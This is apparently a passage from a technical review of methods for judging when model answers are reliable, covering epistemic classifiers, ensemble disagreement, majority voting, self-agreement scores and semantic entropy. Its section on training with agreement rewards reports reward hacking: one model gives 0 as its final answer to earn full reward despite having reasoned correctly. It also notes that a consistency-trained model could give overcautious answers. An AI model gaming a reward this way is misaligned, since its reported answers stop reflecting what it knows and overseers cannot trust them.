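A classifier could instead look for ambiguity in its own training examples. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, took this idea from the philosophical theory that knowledge is justified true belief. They treat a neural network's answer as a belief and look for its justification among similar training examples. Their "epistemic classifier" works in four steps:

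1. The network labels the new input as usual.
2. In a few chosen layers of the network, the program finds the training examples that produced similar activations, the numbers that a layer computes. An example counts as a neighbor if it lies within a fixed distance.
3. The program collects the neighbors' labels from all the chosen layers. If even one layer has no neighbors, the whole collection counts as empty.
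4. It compares the collected labels with the network's answer.

Suppose the network answers "cat". If all the neighbors are cats, the verdict is "I know". If some are cats and some are dogs, it is "I may know". The verdict is "I don't know" if there are no neighbors, which means the input is unfamiliar, or if they are all dogs, which means the network's answer directly conflicts with its training examples.

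The verdicts depend heavily on the distance. If it is tiny, no input has neighbors and every verdict is "I don't know". If it is huge, every input has neighbors of all classes and every verdict is "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that gave the largest share of "I know". They report accuracy for that verdict and for the other two combined:

| Test data | Share with "I know" | Accuracy of "I know" | Accuracy of the other two verdicts |
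|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 59% | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Traffic signs | 49% | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Stability of power grids | 62% | 99.2% | 85.0% |
| Power demand in Italy | 89% | 97.7% | 76.1% |
| Traffic signs altered to deceive the network | 14% | 1.5% | 9.2% |

On ordinary data, the epistemic classifier's verdict was a good guide to whether the network was right, but so was the network's own confidence. A rule that accepted only answers above a certain confidence was right on 99.8% of the digits it accepted, and it accepted slightly more digits than the epistemic classifier did. The neighbors were more useful when someone had altered the images to deceive the network. The confidence rule still accepted 85% of altered digits, though only 2.6% of those answers were right, while the epistemic classifier gave "I know" to almost none. Its protection was incomplete, however. The few altered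 traffic signs that got "I know" were almost all misclassified, because the network's answer and the neighbors agreed on the wrong sign.

The verdict "I may know" is meant for overlapping classes. In a test with two artificial clouds of points, the share of "I know" verdicts fell from almost 100% to 44% as the researchers made the clouds overlap more. Real fuzzy classes may be harder to detect, because the method uses only the training labels. Suppose 60% of people call a certain kind of blurred photograph a cat, and the dataset records only the majority answer. Every neighbor of such a photograph is then labeled "cat", and the verdict is "I know", even though 40% of people would disagree.

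### Disagreement about a bird's legs

An item can belong to a definite class even when the features that identify it are hard to judge. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) studies models that identify birds in two stages. A detector first estimates the probability of each of 112 attributes, such as gray legs. A simple classifier then uses the attributes to choose among 200 species. The researchers trained five detectors separately to measure how much the detectors disagreed about each attribute and how much this affected the choice of species.

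One of the test photographs showed a groove-billed ani, a black bird. The table gives the five detectors' probabilities and, in the last column, their disagreement, calculated with the entropy formula from the previous section.

| Attribute | Five detectors | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | under 0.01 bits |
| Gray legs | 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03, 0.99 | 0.68 bits |
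| "All-purpose" bill | 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03, 0.93 | 0.59 bits |

Two detectors were nearly certain that the legs were gray, and two were nearly certain that they were not. The four split the same way over the bill.

The model labeled the bird a shiny cowbird, another dark species. The agreement about black plumage was correct but did not help separate the two species. When the researchers replaced all five estimates for gray legs with their average, disagreement about the species fell by about 0.26 bits, more than half the average for a test photograph, so leg color was a major source of the conflict. The experiment does not show that leg color caused the mistake, since the model might have chosen the cowbird with the average value too.

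Across all the test photographs, disagreement about the species had a rank correlation of −0.46 to −0.48 with being correct, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. This is stronger than it may look, because answers can only be right or wrong, and with an accuracy of about 78% even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only −0.72. The observed correlation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82, so a wrong answer usually had more disagreement than a right one.

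Disagreement about an attribute is a useful warning only if all the detectors have learned to detect the same thing. In a test with colored shapes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave the attribute labels very little weight in training. The models still classified 99.6% of the images correctly, but their detectors matched the true attributes only 52% of the time, about chance level. When the researchers connected one model's detector to another model's classifier, accuracy fell to about 20%. Each model had developed its own code for the shapes, so a conflict over the attribute "red" was little indication of whether the final answer was right.

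### Changing the model and the input

Models can agree about one input but disagree about another that is almost identical, which makes their agreement fragile. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) gives the example of a university that screens applicants with ten equally good models. The models split five to five on one applicant but unanimously accept another whose grade average is 0.01 higher.

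The RAD method therefore changes both the model and the input. Singh and colleagues trained 25 decision trees on different random samples of the training data. For each test case, they created 99 similar cases by moving it part of the way toward one of its ten nearest training examples. The 25 models then labeled all 100 cases, and the researchers calculated two scores. One measures how far the models agree with each other, and the other measures how far each model keeps the same answer across the similar cases. Both scores correct for chance:

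score = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose that 13 models label all 100 cases "good" and the other 12 label them all "bad". Two randomly chosen models agree 48% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance, so the score for agreement between models is −0.04. Each model gives only one answer, so the score for stability is 1. Singh and colleagues treat scores above 0.5 as high, which leads to four kinds of prediction:

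| Agreement between models | Stability of each model | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The prediction is robust |
| Low | High | The models place the boundary between classes differently |
| High | Low | The models agree on the boundary, and the case lies close to it |
| Low | Low | The models disagree and are individually unstable |

Robust predictions were right 91% of the time on average, while the other three kinds were right roughly as often as chance. Most predictions were robust, including more than 80% of those on real data.

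Measuring agreement among the 25 models, without altering the inputs, provided much of this benefit. Singh and colleagues tested how accurate a model became as they discarded cases, starting with the most ambiguous. RAD had the best average rank, and it did better than the agreement measure on 11 of the 17 real datasets and worse on six, but its advantage over that measure was not statistically significant. The stability score seems most useful for explaining why a case is ambiguous.

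One of the datasets where plain agreement did better contains wines that tasters graded for quality, a typical fuzzy class. RAD identified many ambiguous wines in the middle grades, 5 to 7, where models disagreed and were unstable, and none in grades 3 and 9. Singh and colleagues suggest that the tasters' grades may be inconsistent or the middle grades poorly defined, and that a scale of low, medium and high might work better. The extreme grades may be less clear than they appear, because the method handles one grade at a time and wines graded 3 or 9 are very rare in this dataset. Models can easily agree that almost every wine is not a 9 even if they can't recognize one that is.

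### Language models on borderline questions

If language models had learned human categories well, we might expect them to be unsure about the same items as people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including those from Princeton. They grouped the items by how similarly the models represented the words internally. The groups matched the human categories moderately well. Each model's best layer typically scored about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

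The models did much worse on typicality, with correlations to human ratings below 0.2 for most of them. Typicality predicts which items people disagree about, so these representations would be a poor way to find borderline items. But the typicality test used stored representations of single words rather than answers to questions, and it could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. A model might judge typicality better if asked directly.

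Companies that use AI agents in regulated industries have to check whether the agents follow the rules. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) to sort 832 conditions from such rules into "decidable" (a fixed procedure can settle it) and "judgment". Whether logs have been kept for 24 months is decidable, but someone has to judge whether a disclosure is "adequate".

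On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from a US financial regulator, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The models also changed their answers when Rhodes put a condition into a different standard phrasing without changing its meaning:

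| Model | Changed its answer on disputed conditions | Changed its answer on undisputed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 27% |

In a second test, with paraphrases written by another model, Claude Sonnet also changed its answer more often on disputed conditions (25%) than on undisputed ones (8%). Llama showed little extra instability on disputed conditions in either test.

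Rhodes considers the objection that these conditions are ambiguous. He argues that genuine ambiguity should make the models hedge on the same conditions, lean in no particular direction and give stable answers when the wording changes. Instead, they gave firm and opposite verdicts, and some models reversed theirs.

The absence of hedging is weak evidence against ambiguity, because the instructions forbade hedging. A model that leaned 52 to 48 toward "decidable" had to give the same one-word answer as a model that was certain. Reversals are also weak evidence against it. The Princeton students were just as firm when they had to answer yes or no, and 30% of them changed their minds about the parachute, while none did about the car.

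The models also seem to have disagreed partly because they were not equally strict. Of the regulatory conditions, GPT-4o called 41 decidable and Llama called 145 decidable, including 39 of those 41. Their kappa was 0.20, and it would have been only 0.23 if Llama's 145 had included all 41. People who share an idea of a category but have different thresholds would disagree in the same way.

Other results support Rhodes better. GPT-4o was the strictest model on regulations but the most lenient on 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, where it called 62 decidable and Llama only 48. A fixed difference in strictness cannot explain that reversal. Rhodes also had one person sort 53 financial rules into decidable, in-between and judgment. The models disagreed on 34% of all the rules but on 44.7% after Rhodes removed the in-between ones, which implies that they disagreed on 17 of the 38 rules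 the person found clear and on only one of the 15 in-between rules. With a single annotator the numbers are uncertain, but conflict between models does not seem to have been a reliable sign of a borderline item.

Rhodes accepts that some of the conditions are "genuinely grey", but his practical conclusion does not depend on how many are. If a condition has a definite answer, a single model may get it wrong, and if it has none, a firm answer from the model is misleading.

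### Agreement on a borderline item

Agreement can increase without a matching gain in accuracy. Rhodes gave the same four models longer instructions, with a step-by-step procedure and eight worked examples. The models then agreed unanimously on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disputed. Judged against another language model's labels, they were right on only 57.7% of these, compared with 88.8% of the conditions on which they had agreed without the longer instructions. Their earlier majority answers on the same 71 conditions were right 49.3% of the time, so the instructions did help, but always answering "decidable" would have been right on 74.6%.

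Part of the agreement also depended on the choice of examples. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were also correct, the models were unanimous on a partly different set of conditions and were right on 75.9% of those. Similarly, a short passage about competitions or a nursing home changed whether people called dancing a sport.

Models can also share a convention that isn't in their instructions. On the rules for the credit agent, all four models called 41 of the 73 rules decidable. According to the rule set's labels, seven of these needed judgment, so the unanimous answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% on the regulations. Rhodes suggests that the wording misled the models. For example, the agent itself fills in a field called "customer_consent_logged", so checking that field would only confirm the agent's own account, even though a rule about it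 looks like one a computer could check.

The number of shared errors depends on how borderline rules are counted. Twenty rules in the set were marked as needing both a fixed check and judgment, and Rhodes counted them all as judgment. Only four others needed judgment alone, so at least three of the seven shared errors were on rules marked "both". Someone who counted those rules as decidable would score those unanimous answers as correct.

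## One language model sampled many times

Exam questions in science and mathematics are easier to score than borderline rules because each has one official answer. Researchers have used these questions to test whether an answer is more likely to be correct when a language model gives it repeatedly.

### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The standard method at the time had the model pick its most probable word at every step, which gives a single chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead had the model choose its words partly at random, collected 40 chains for each question and returned the most common final answer.

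One of their questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. With the standard method, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the random chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Sampling many chains relies on sound reasoning reaching the right answer by several routes while mistakes lead to different answers. This is Lewis's argument about false witnesses, with 40 samples from one model in place of separate witnesses. The weakness is that the model may make the same mistake in every sample.

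With PaLM, a Google model, voting raised accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On four sets of common-sense and science questions, the gains were between 1 and 6 points. Five or ten chains were usually enough for most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains with higher probability under the model, but accuracy on the math problems stayed about the same (74.1%) because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its chains.

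They also noticed that the majority answer was right more often when more chains agreed with it. They suggested that low agreement could identify questions that a model can't answer reliably. Developers now use self-agreement to decide whether to accept an answer, send the question to a more expensive model or draw more samples.

Agreement between samples has to meet a higher standard as a confidence score than it does in voting. Voting helps if the right answer is the most common one on enough questions, but a confidence score also has to separate those questions from the ones where a wrong answer is the most common.

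### Self-agreement as a confidence score

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested self-agreement on two sets of hard questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each took 25 questions from each set and put every question to two versions of a model, 50 times per version. This produced 5,000 answers per participant and 265,000 in all.

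The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Some runners compared nano with mini, some compared mini with the full GPT-4.1, and the rest compared mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step. This gave six combinations of model and instruction for each set of questions, and twelve rank correlations in total between self-agreement and whether the majority answer was right.

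All twelve were positive, and they were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and report AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85. Self-agreement was informative in every combination, but for some models it ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The table shows four of the combinations on GPQA.

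| Model | Average self-agreement | Majority answer right | Self-agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% of answers | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% of answers | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% of answers | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% of answers | 48% | 0.20 |

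Samples from the full GPT-4.1 agreed with each other most, but the model was no more accurate than mini. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. The figures imply that its majority answers were wrong about 65% of the time when agreement was lower. For mini, they imply error rates of 36% when agreement was high and about 68% otherwise.

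Ding suggests that the cause may be training models to give answers that people prefer, which developers usually do after a model's initial training. This training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Lucky guesses also limit how well any confidence score can do on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives a formula for the limit. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. To be right 48% of the time, it must know about 31% of the answers and guess another 17% correctly. Nothing in its output distinguishes those lucky guesses from its wrong ones, so they win only half of their bets against wrong answers. The highest possible AUROC is then

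(31 × 1 + 17 × 0.5) ÷ 48 = 0.82

GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.20 on GPQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6, so lucky guesses can explain only part of the weak correlation. Many of its errors were also systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried them, even though the runners had written their own prompts. More samples would not have corrected these errors, and Ding found signs that Anthropic's Claude models share some of them. A few may not be the model's errors, since some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer.

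Telling mini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on both sets of questions. It also raised the correlation on GPQA from 0.26 to 0.38, an increase of borderline statistical significance, but barely raised it on AIME.

### The order of the options

A model can repeatedly choose the same option because of its letter rather than its content. If the model sees a question 50 times with the options in the same order, a habit of avoiding one letter affects all 50 answers. Ding checked for this with 48 GPQA questions, chosen so that each letter was the right answer 12 times. GPT-4.1 and mini answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

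Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever answer was in that position, although D should have been correct about 25% of the time. Some of the changes must have come from questions on which the samples were already divided. But mini usually had high self-agreement on well over half of GPQA questions, so the 65% on which its answer changed almost certainly included some with high self-agreement.

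Accuracy also fell when the order changed, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With only 48 questions, the margins of error overlap, and Ding calls the result suggestive. Avoiding D would not by itself cause this drop, because the right answers were already spread evenly over the four letters. Users who rely on self-agreement for multiple-choice questions could shuffle the options between samples, which would lower self-agreement for answers that depend on position.

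### Comparing signals and saving samples

Ding compared three signals of whether mini's answers were correct on 50 GPQA questions. Self-agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness. Stated confidence, averaged over ten ratings from 0 to 100, had a correlation of 0.21, although mini gave a readable rating on only 39 of the questions. The third signal, the probability mini assigned to the word "True" when asked whether its majority answer was correct, had a correlation of 0.19. The margins of error are too wide to show which signal is best. Averaging the rankings gave a correlation of 0.30, which was no improvement on self-agreement alone.

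Self-agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops as soon as the answers reach a consensus. It needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answers were wrong just as often. For mini reasoning step by step, it needed 82% fewer. The rule works because once most of the early samples agree, later ones seldom change the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong. It can therefore reduce the number of samples without identifying errors.

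Ding also simulated a common way to control costs, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its self-agreement is low. This method answered 30% to 36% of the questions correctly, depending on the threshold. On their own, GPT-4.1 answered 33% correctly and mini, the cheaper model, answered 40%. The method did worse than mini alone partly because GPT-4.1 was no better than mini at the hard questions it received.

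The runners for these results did not log which exact model versions they used or when, and they may have shared code. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini in May 2026 on 48 GPQA questions, using one prompt, 20 samples per question and known versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again had higher self-agreement (0.89 against 0.82) and the same accuracy as mini (48%). The correlation between self-agreement and being right was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. The repeat supports the finding that GPT-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate, but it is too small to confirm that self-agreement was a worse guide for GPT-4.1 than for mini.

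The GPT-4.1 models are older than today's leading models and were not trained to reason at length before answering. The 48% therefore describes one older model on one set of difficult questions, and is not a general error rate for high-agreement answers.

### Why voting can hurt most questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked how often majority voting lowers accuracy. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA questions 64 times. For every question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote over all 64 answers.

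| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average. This can happen because a vote over all the samples makes accuracy on each question either 0% or 100%. Suppose the right answer gets 20% of the samples and one wrong answer gets 50%. A single sample is right 20% of the time, but the vote is always wrong, so voting loses 20 points. If the right answer gets 60% of the samples, the vote is always right, so voting gains 40 points. On a test with six questions of the first kind and four of the second, voting lowers accuracy on six questions but raises average accuracy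 from 36% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60%) to 40%.

Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, because a right answer that loses the vote has at most half of the samples. With four options, it can raise accuracy by almost 75 points, because a right answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples.

Bahuguna's figures imply that Qwen's vote was right on about 73 of the 198 questions. On 112, the model sometimes gave the right answer, but a wrong answer won the vote. On the remaining 13 or so, it never gave the right answer.

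The 56.6% figure counts a fall from 5% to zero the same as a fall from 45% to zero. Voting can lower accuracy on some questions, but that is not a reason to stop voting, because a user who cannot tell which questions those are still gets slightly more right answers on average. There was no gain on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had held back to test predictions made in advance, where Qwen was right 31.8% of the time with or without voting.

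Users would gain much more if they could tell the questions apart. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are upper bounds because reaching them requires knowing the right answers. Bahuguna estimates that the achievable improvement is a few points smaller.

Bahuguna used self-agreement to decide whether to take a larger vote. He drew eight samples, accepted their majority answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64. This rule's accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, with 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. As in Ding's simulation, self-agreement saved samples but did not improve the answers.

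The answers with the highest self-agreement were unreliable. Qwen's were right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama's highest-agreement answers were right less often than the ones on which its samples agreed least, but Llama is an extreme case, since its single answers were barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

### Counting some votes more than others

Bahuguna also looked for signs of correctness within individual answers, using the probability that Qwen gave each option as it wrote its chosen letter. Even when an answer disagreed with the majority, in the median case the model gave its chosen letter at least 700 million times the probability of any other. By then the model had already reached an answer in its reasoning, so the probability mainly reflected that conclusion and gave little indication of whether it was right.

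The probabilities gave some indication of which questions the model would get right. But they could not tell right from wrong among 64 answers to the same question, which improving the vote would require.

Althoubi reached a similar result with a larger set of signals, including the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The study tested seven ways of weighting the votes on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote showed a statistically significant improvement. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The study did not test discarding low-scoring answers before the vote, which might work better.

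### Switching reasoning on and off

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer. This could make self-agreement more trustworthy by removing careless mistakes, or less trustworthy if the reasoning leads to the same wrong answer each time. Comparing a reasoning model with an older one cannot show which effect is stronger, because the two usually also differ in size and training.

Althoubi avoided this problem with Qwen3, an open model whose users can switch reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Versions with 8 billion and 32 billion weights answered every question eight times in each mode. The questions came from GPQA, three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

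The study measured how often wrong answers coincide with a *collision index*. Suppose a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a. The index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

where the sum is over the different wrong answers. This is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from the n, are the same. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them are identical and the other two differ from those and from each other, the index is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.4. It is 0 if all six wrong answers are different and 1 if all six are the same.

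| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, the model's wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. This could have happened only because the model solves the easier problems when it reasons, leaving those with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on only the problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. One comparison had too few such problems to use, but in the other nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on. A preference for certain answer letters does not explain the increase either, since the weights and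 the options were the same in both modes.

Taken alone, this should make voting less effective, because a vote can discard wrong answers that are scattered but not one that many samples share. However, reasoning also made mistakes less common. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the model was wrong on more than half of its samples for 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The spread of wrong answers can decide the vote only on these problems, because the right answer wins whenever most samples are right.

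On MATH-500, moving from one sample to a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, both for the four reasoning models in the study and for the four others. The reasoning models gained fewer points only because they had fewer errors to remove. For example, a rise in accuracy from 96% to 97% removes a quarter of the errors, as does a rise from 88% to 91%.

On problems that a model mostly got wrong, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A lower rate would be expected if the reasoning models gave the same wrong answer more often, but the difference could be due to chance. Reasoning models now get most of their answers wrong on so few problems that the study had little data on such cases.

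Self-agreement was a much better confidence score here than in Ding's GPQA results. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 for the smaller Qwen3 with reasoning on and 0.95 with reasoning off, and 0.94 and 0.96 for the larger version. On the other four question sets combined, the AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.89, again slightly higher with reasoning off, though not on every set. Reasoning improved the answers but did not make self-agreement a better guide to whether they were correct.

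Althoubi suggests that the concentration of errors explains why Bahuguna's rule failed. That cannot explain the failure in the two models Bahuguna tested, because neither was a reasoning model. Their samples also often agreed on wrong answers, so this tendency does not depend on a reasoning mode, even if reasoning strengthens it.

### One popular wrong answer

Samples could agree on a wrong answer for two reasons. The question might have one wrong answer that the model usually prefers, so that even independent samples keep landing on it. Alternatively, something else might link the samples in a set. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement the first reason can explain, using Ding's data:

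1. They took a set of 50 answers whose majority was wrong and set it aside.
2. From other sets of answers to the same question, they estimated how often the model was right and how its wrong answers were divided.
3. They simulated new sets of 50 independent answers with those proportions, and kept the simulated sets whose majority was wrong.
4. They compared the average self-agreement in the simulated sets with that in the real ones.

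When GPT-4.1's majority answer to a GPQA question was wrong, about 86% of the samples gave that answer on average. The simulated figure was about 79%. If the wrong answers had been split evenly among the three wrong options, the figure would have been below 40%. Most of the agreement therefore came from one wrong option being popular on that question.

Across the GPT-4.1 models, a fixed preference for particular wrong answers reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open models in the Qwen and Gemma families. In all ten combinations of model and question set, the fixed preference reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

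The difference could come from the way GPT-4.1 makes mistakes or from the prompts, and the data cannot separate the two. The new samples came from one fixed prompt, whereas Ding's runners had each written their own. Suppose a model always gives the wrong answer 12 to one runner's prompt and the wrong answer 15 to another's. Self-agreement is perfect in each set, but someone who pools the sets would conclude that the model is evenly split, and would simulate much less agreement than there really was. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the preferred answer to vary between sets, their simulations produced more than enough agreement to account for the gap on AIME.

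When mini answered the same question in two sets, its majority answers differed 40% of the time on GPQA and 82% of the time on AIME. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one set agreed on a GPQA answer, the majority answer in the other set was different 17% of the time. The records do not show what else changed between the two sets. Still, high self-agreement under one prompt did not guarantee that the model would give the same answer under another.

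If a model's answers agree mostly because it has a fixed preference, more samples add little evidence that an answer is right. The hypothetical model's unanimous answers, for example, were right 80% of the time after either ten samples or a hundred. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification" because answers with high agreement in their data were more likely to be right, but never close to certain.

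### Training on agreement

Developers can also use agreement as a reward in training, but a model can then learn to agree with itself without becoming more accurate. *TTRL* (2025) has a model answer each unlabeled question many times and rewards the answers that match the majority. The trained models outperformed the majority votes they had learned from and came close to models trained on the true answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward, and its accuracy on new mathematics problems roughly doubled. But on a large and difficult training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and later collapsed, just as agreement jumped, because the model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes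 a smaller model that worked out the right answers to two different science questions, then gave 0 as its final answer to both and earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse by using a few labeled problems to decide when to stop early, by taking the majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained, or by training on easier problems. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent in a broader sense, such as giving the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses. They also warn against making consistency the only goal, since a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving overcautious, unhelpful answers.

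## Free-text answers compared by meaning

A program can easily count votes for a multiple-choice option or a number, but people mostly ask language models questions that call for sentences, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose we sample ten answers about when Condorcet published his jury theorem, and all ten give the same year in different words, such as "He published it in 1785" and "The theorem dates from 1785". A program that compares strings of characters finds ten different answers and a self-agreement of 0.1. Counting shared words can cause the opposite error, treating different answers as the same. "He published it in 1785" and "He published it in 1788" share four of their five words but contradict each other.

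### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. Another language model judges this with the question in view, because "1785" makes no claim by itself. The program compares each new answer with the first answer in every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
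3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

The original version weights the answers by their probability under the model. Simple counts work about as well, and they can be used with models whose developers don't reveal those probabilities.

If seven of the ten answers about Condorcet give 1785, two give 1788 and one gives 1794, there are three groups, and the semantic entropy is

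−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits

If all ten answers give the same year, semantic entropy is 0. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits in both cases. Semantic entropy also depends on how the dissenting answers are split. If all three gave 1788, self-agreement would still be 0.7, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.88 bits.

The grouping can separate compatible answers. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Requiring entailment in only one direction would fix this case, but it would also group "1998" with a precise but wrong date in 1998.

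Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

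### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, a related method that Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, compares one answer with further samples. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) describes a version in which another model judges whether each sample contradicts the answer, and the score is the share of samples that do. Other versions compare the wording (*Self-Attention as Transport*, 2026).

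Semantic entropy scores a question, while SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer. If the ten samples about Condorcet split seven, two and one, the entropy is 1.16 bits whichever answer the user received. SelfCheckGPT gives 1785 a score of 0.3, because three samples contradict it, and 1794 a score of 0.9, because nine do. SelfCheckGPT can therefore single out an unusual answer to a question that the model usually answers consistently.

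It isn't clear which method detects errors better. Mittal and Mittal tested both on two small models, and each method did slightly better on one of them. But the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Results in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered trivia, general-knowledge, biology and arithmetic questions from five datasets. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy based on exact wordings scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy did about equally well on models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

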